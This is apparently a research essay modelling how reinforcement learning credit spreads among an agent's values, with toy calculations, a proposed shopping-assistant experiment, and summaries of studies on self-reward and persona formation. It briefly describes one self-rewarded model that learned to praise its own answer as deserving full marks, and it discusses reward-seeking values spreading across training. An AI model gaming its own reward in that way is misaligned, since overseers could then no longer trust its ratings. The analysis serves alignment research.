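Suppose the new cleaning robot has three values, all so weak that it still chooses evenly among its three rooms. The first favours dust and the second favours the charger, both of which are in the kitchen. The third favours quiet, and so favours the hall. Let b be 1 for the room a value favours and 0 for the others. The robot goes to the kitchen, which has an advantage of +3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the dust and charger values each gain 0.1 × 3 × (1 − 1/3), or 0.2. The quiet value loses 0.1, even though it was active too.

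Reward doesn't select a single value when several favour the same action. The dust and charger values both favour the kitchen, so they share the credit for going there, and neither grows relative to the other. Because their effects add up, the robot settles on the kitchen sooner, and each value ends up with a smaller weight than it would have had alone. If the dust value favoured the kitchen three times as strongly, it would get most of the credit, as the footprints did when the robot learned to predict dust. Credit can also go to traits that didn't contribute to the reward, as Soubki and colleagues found with traits that spread alongside rewarded ones.

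### When more influence stops bringing more credit

A value that gains weight makes its favoured action more common, which gives the value more chances to earn credit. In any one situation, this rich-get-richer loop weakens over time. Once the robot goes to the kitchen 98% of the time, the kitchen's advantage is only 0.09, and the term in brackets has fallen from 2/3 to 0.02. A kitchen visit then adds about 0.00018 to the dust value's weight, roughly a thousandth of what the first visit added.

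A value that already dominates in one situation can therefore grow much further only by gaining influence in situations where the agent still has something to learn.

An agent that chooses its own situations could restart the loop. If a value steers the agent towards situations that trigger that value, the value will be active more often and receive more credit, as in the heroin example. Other values can prevent this only while they have enough influence over the agent's choices. Developers usually choose a language model's training prompts, which makes this less likely. It may matter more for agents that work on long tasks and decide what to do next.

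### When values compete

Action probabilities must add up to one, so one action can become more likely only if others become less likely, but the weights of values have no fixed total. In the formula above, the weights of the dust and charger values can both grow, and the two values compete only where they favour different rooms.

Values may not compete even then if they apply in different situations. Suppose the dust is always in the kitchen on Mondays, and on Fridays the robot's battery is low and the charger is in the hall. The robot always sweeps the kitchen on Mondays and goes to the hall on Fridays. An agent could act with complete certainty in fifty situations and have a different value behind each choice.

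An agent with several values can also look as if it has only one. *Shard Theory* suggests that if shards negotiated perfectly, the agent would behave roughly as if it were maximising one blended objective. An agent that consistently pursues 0.7 × dust + 0.3 × charge does in a sense have a single goal, but both values still affect what it does.

So dominance requires conflict. One value has to favour a different action from the others in the same situation, and keep winning there.

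### How far gains carry

Some behaviours generalize well beyond the cases they were trained on. In the experiments with the key and the hammer, a model learned to switch tools on a rule where it had never tried switching during training. When Barzdukas and colleagues trained a model only on questions that Alice answers correctly, it also stopped answering as Bob on all the other questions.

Helpful traits can also carry over to situations outside training. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate OpenAI's finding that RL on realistic scenarios can make a model more truthful and more open to correction in general. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B with GRPO for 100 steps. The model improved on beneficial traits in subject areas outside its training and on separate alignment tests. Prompts that told it to play a harmful character were also less likely to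 make it misbehave.

The same method gave much weaker results on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. How much carries over evidently varies between models, so it would have to be measured in each case. These results also don't show that anything was displaced, because a model can become more truthful everywhere without becoming less kind.

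### A worked example with two situations

How much learning has to carry over between situations before one value starts to displace another? Suppose the robot has two values: A favours the dustiest room, and B favours the room a resident last asked for. On weekdays nobody is at home and the requests are out of date, so following A earns a reward of 1 and following B earns 0. At weekends, A earns 0.9 and B earns 1. The robot is equally likely to follow either value at first, and it trains equally on weekdays and weekends.

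Let p be the probability of following A, and let A's lead be its logit minus B's. Under the ordinary softmax update, the lead changes at a rate of

2 × p × (1 − p) × (A's reward − B's reward)

When A and B are equally likely, A's lead grows at a rate of 0.5 on weekdays and shrinks at a rate of 0.05 at weekends. If weekdays and weekends had separate weights, B would come to dominate at weekends and the robot would keep both values.

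Now suppose the situations share some weights, so that a share c of every update in one carries over to the other. At first, A's lead at weekends changes at a rate of

0.5 × c − 0.05

A therefore gains on B at weekends once more than a tenth of the weekday update carries over, even though B earns more then. This threshold is the ratio of the two reward gaps, 0.1 and 1. Running the equations forward with exact gradients gives the following results.

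| Share that carries over | A's highest share at weekends | When B leads at weekends |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | From the start |
| 10% | 50% | From the start |
| 50% | 73% | After about 60 units of time |
| 90% | Over 99.99% | After more than 100,000 units |
| 100% | Approaches 100% | Never |

In the third row, A reaches about 96% on weekdays after 18 units. By then the weekday updates are very small, so little carries over, and the weekend rewards start to have more effect. B catches up with A after about 60 units and reaches 90% after about 170. Without carry-over, it would have reached 90% after 66.

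With 100% carry-over, the robot can't treat weekends differently from weekdays. A earns 0.95 on average and B earns 0.5, so always following A is the best such a robot can do. In every other row, the robot can tell weekends from weekdays, and A's lead at weekends is temporary, though with 90% carry-over it would outlast almost any training run.

For B to recover, the robot must also keep trying it. Suppose that after 18 units, when A is at 73%, the robot begins to follow whichever value is stronger. It then follows A every weekend and earns 0.9 each time. The average is now also 0.9, so the advantage is zero and the strengths of A and B stop changing. The robot therefore keeps following A every weekend, although B would earn more.

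A robot that samples from its policy avoids this in theory, but the result in the 90% row is nearly the same. B's share falls to about 1 in 12,000, so B would appear in only about one in 1,500 groups of eight attempts.

A reference penalty would help here. With a strength of 0.1 and the original even odds as the reference, the best policy almost always follows A on weekdays and follows B about 73% of the time at weekends. Both values would survive, but the agent would follow the slightly worse one on about a quarter of weekend days.

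### A value that influences its own reward

So far, the rewards have come from outside the agent. If a value can also affect the reward, an early lead can become self-justifying.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on rewards it chose for itself. The prompts were mostly about the model, including questions about AI risk and its own welfare, along with moral dilemmas. After each answer, Zhong asked the model to choose a reward from 0 to 9, without giving it criteria, and GRPO used that number as the answer's reward. The rating itself was rewarded only for being a valid number, so training did not directly favour high ratings.

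There were 60 runs, each lasting 600 steps, with four prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. In half of the runs, the follow-up told the model that it was being trained and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other half, it only asked for a grade. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

Each training run produced a different result. Some models claimed human-like feelings, some expressed bliss or love for the universe, one sounded like a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. One learned to praise its own answer as a complete draft that deserved full marks. Before training, the model always said it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, its claimed identities ranged from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong found that most of the trained models gave largely consistent answers across questions,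 so each run seems to have settled on one character.

A toy calculation shows why self-reward could cause this. With an outside grader, the reward gap that makes a trait spread can stay the same however common the trait becomes. Suppose instead that the model grades its own answers and rates a trait more highly the more common it is in them, so that the gap is p − 0.3, where p is the trait's frequency. The trait then dies out if it is below 30% and takes over if it is above. If luck brought the trait to 28% in one run and 32% in another, it would disappear in the first and take over in the second.

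The experiment is weak evidence that this is what happened. Zhong calls it "mostly a toy project" and says most of the design choices were not ablated, meaning varied one at a time to see which mattered. The model also rated itself highly before training. In a test of the grading question at that stage, it named a single number in only 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those were 9. Many trained models also answered "yes" to almost any question, which inflates the count of those claiming to be conscious.

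Another useful control would replace the self-ratings with coin flips. When Mao and colleagues trained a model 32 times with random rewards, the runs also diverged. If coin flips produced equally varied and consistent characters, the model's ratings would not be needed to explain the result.

The same reward can also lead to different characters. *what am i if not an ai* describes RL that discouraged two models from identifying themselves as AI, with smaller rewards for being engaging and coherent. The Mistral model became much the same person in every run, usually a Catholic American from an immigrant family. The Llama model became a different person each time, though always an outdoorsy, working-class American. This may be because Mistral started with one human character that was much more likely than the rest, while Llama started with several that were about equally likely.

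*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) also describes training as selecting among characters. It proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, one character could dominate without a single value dominating, because a character can care about honesty, kindness and good grammar at once, and selecting it would strengthen all three. However, *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a speculative forum post, suggests that weak RL might amplify existing characters, while strong RL produces strategies that match no human-like character. Its evidence is that models' written reasoning can become harder to read under strong RL.

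There is better evidence that self-generated rewards narrow a model's behaviour in ordinary tasks. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems without an answer key, by rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer. This made the most common answer more common still, whether or not it was correct. Entropy collapsed, the reasoning got shorter, and the model solved fewer problems when given several attempts.

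*Co-RL* (Li, 2026) weakens this loop by training several separate models that reward each other. Models from different families and of different sizes make fewer of the same mistakes, so they are less likely to confirm each other's errors. This kept behaviour more varied and reduced collapse, with average gains of 3.0% to 8.6% across seven text benchmarks. A value can't support itself in the same way when its reward comes from models that don't share it.

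### The best case for one dominant value

The strongest argument that one value would come to dominate assumes varied training and a value that is useful nearly everywhere, such as pleasing the grader or doing what the user asks. It doesn't depend on luck or on self-reward.

In the two-situation example, the other situation had to pass on more than a tenth of its update for A to gain at weekends. Suppose there are 20 other situations, each of which gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B and gets as much training as the weekends do. Each then needs to pass on only a little more than 0.5%, because the contributions add up. A specialised value such as B is useful in only one situation, so it gets no such help. *Physics of RL* attributes this advantage to reward-seeking. Apollo Research's framework also predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies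 that work across environments. In the proof by Huang and colleagues, general problem-solving methods have a similar advantage.

B's recovery in the example also relied on weekday learning coming to an end. In large training runs, developers keep adding new tasks. Suppose new tasks that favour A keep raising its lead at weekends by 0.02 per unit of time. B's own push at weekends is strongest at even odds, where it is 0.05, and it weakens as either value gets ahead. The result depends on where A starts:

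- **If A starts below 89% at weekends**, B's push wins until A is down to about 11%, where the two pushes balance. Both values survive.
- **If A starts above 89%**, B is too rare to push back hard enough, and A's share keeps rising towards 100%.

So two agents with the same rewards and the same stream of tasks could end up with different values because one had a larger early lead. If the steady push were more than 0.05, A would take over from any starting point. This is the most convincing route to lasting dominance we have seen, because it needs only shared weights, the softmax update and a steady supply of new tasks.

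But dominance also requires the general value to conflict with the specialised one. If doing what the user asks and following local requests usually lead to the same action, the same rewards can strengthen both.

### The best case for lasting plurality

The same example can also be used to argue that an agent would keep several values. The agent learns to follow B at weekends as long as it can tell weekends from weekdays, keeps trying B and eventually has nothing new to learn about weekdays. Large language models are very good at telling situations apart, so they may be able to keep a different value for each. Several values can also share credit, and a value that has become dominant in one situation stops growing there. An agent trained on many kinds of task, each rewarding something different, would then end up with many values.

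*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes a more ambitious argument, using a model of selection among agents. The agents choose between completing a task and treating people properly, and those that earn rewards produce more copies. Under the model's basic form of selection, the type of agent that multiplies fastest is the one that, in each situation, takes each action as often as people reward it. Any other type multiplies more slowly, by the KL divergence between the reward frequencies and its own choice frequencies, averaged over situations.

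Suppose that in some situation people reward only good conduct in 70% of rounds and only task completion in the other 30%. If every copy of an agent always chose good conduct, the whole family of copies would earn nothing in any round that rewarded task completion. A family that splits its choices 70/30 has some copies that earn reward in every round. A family that splits them 90/10 does too, but its log growth would be about 0.15 lower per round on average, so after ten rounds the 70/30 family would typically be about 4.7 times as large.

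RL generally doesn't work in the same way, though if it did, this would be a strong reason to expect plurality. Policy gradient methods maximise average reward. Always choosing good conduct earns 0.7 on average, while choosing it 70% of the time earns 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. Ordinary RL would therefore push the agent towards good conduct every time, which is a policy with zero entropy, and this would reduce the task value's influence in that situation.

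The result is also less favourable when training rewards only one thing. According to *Alignment by Socialization*, a test environment that rewards only task completion favours agents that always choose the task, and each session in it can undo some of what the agent learned from people. If learning is cumulative, reversing deeper social training takes proportionally more of these sessions. Whether an agent keeps several values therefore depends on its training environment as much as on the agent, because it keeps them only while training rewards more than one thing.

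On balance, the dominance argument doesn't hold as a general rule. Its first three premises fail often enough that an agent with several values will usually keep more than one. But a general value could suppress a specialised one where they conflict, if enough of the general value carries over to those situations and the agent rarely acts on the specialised value during training.

### An experiment that could decide

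The two expectations differ on how an agent's values change as training becomes more varied, and researchers could test this with current methods.

An experiment could start with an open language model that acts as a shopping assistant, and use example purchases to teach it to value both low price and low carbon emissions. When these conflict, the model should choose the cheaper product about half the time in every kind of purchase. The experiment would then train the model with GRPO. For furniture, the low-emission choice would earn a reward of 1 and the cheaper choice 0.9. For every other kind of purchase, the cheaper choice would earn 1 and the low-emission choice 0.

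The most important variable is the number of other kinds of purchase, for example 1, 5 or 20, with the total number of attempts on them and the number on furniture both held fixed. Half the runs should also force the assistant to choose the low-emission furniture in 5% of its attempts, and correct the update for this. That would show whether a decline in the emissions value comes from too little sampling. Some runs should swap the roles of the two values, in case the model already leaned towards one of them. Others should give a reward of 1 to furniture choices that follow either value. If the price value still came to dominate furniture choices in those runs, its lead could not come from the furniture rewards.

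Before the main runs, the researchers could measure carry-over by training the model briefly on each kind of purchase separately and recording how much its furniture choices change. The sum of these effects predicts whether the price value will gain on furniture at the start of the main runs. If the prediction fails, the simple model of carry-over is wrong, whatever happens later in those runs.

To measure the model's values, the researchers should offer it products with many different prices and emissions, including kinds of purchase it never saw in training, and estimate how much more it will pay to avoid a kilogram of emissions. Entropy would not be enough, since both expectations allow it to fall to zero. If the model always buys the cheapest product, however small the saving and however large the emissions, the emissions value no longer affects its choices. The researchers should repeat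 the test at regular intervals and continue well past the point where the reward stops rising, because a slow recovery can look like permanent dominance.

If consolidation is right, the amount the model will pay to avoid emissions, even when buying furniture, should fall towards zero as the number of other purchases grows, and stay there with further training. If learning is situation-specific, the model should keep paying to avoid emissions when it buys furniture but choose the cheapest option elsewhere. A result in between is quite likely. For example, the emissions value could persist only in the runs with the extra 5% of low-emission choices, which would mean that the price value became dominant in the other runs because the model sampled too few low-emission choices.

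A final test would check whether a value that no longer affects choices is still in the network. The researchers could reward the model for low-emission choices in a new kind of purchase and count how many training steps it takes to learn them. They could then do the same with a copy that received the same RL but never had the emissions value. If the first model learns much faster, and also starts to avoid emissions again when it buys furniture, RL had suppressed the value without erasing it.
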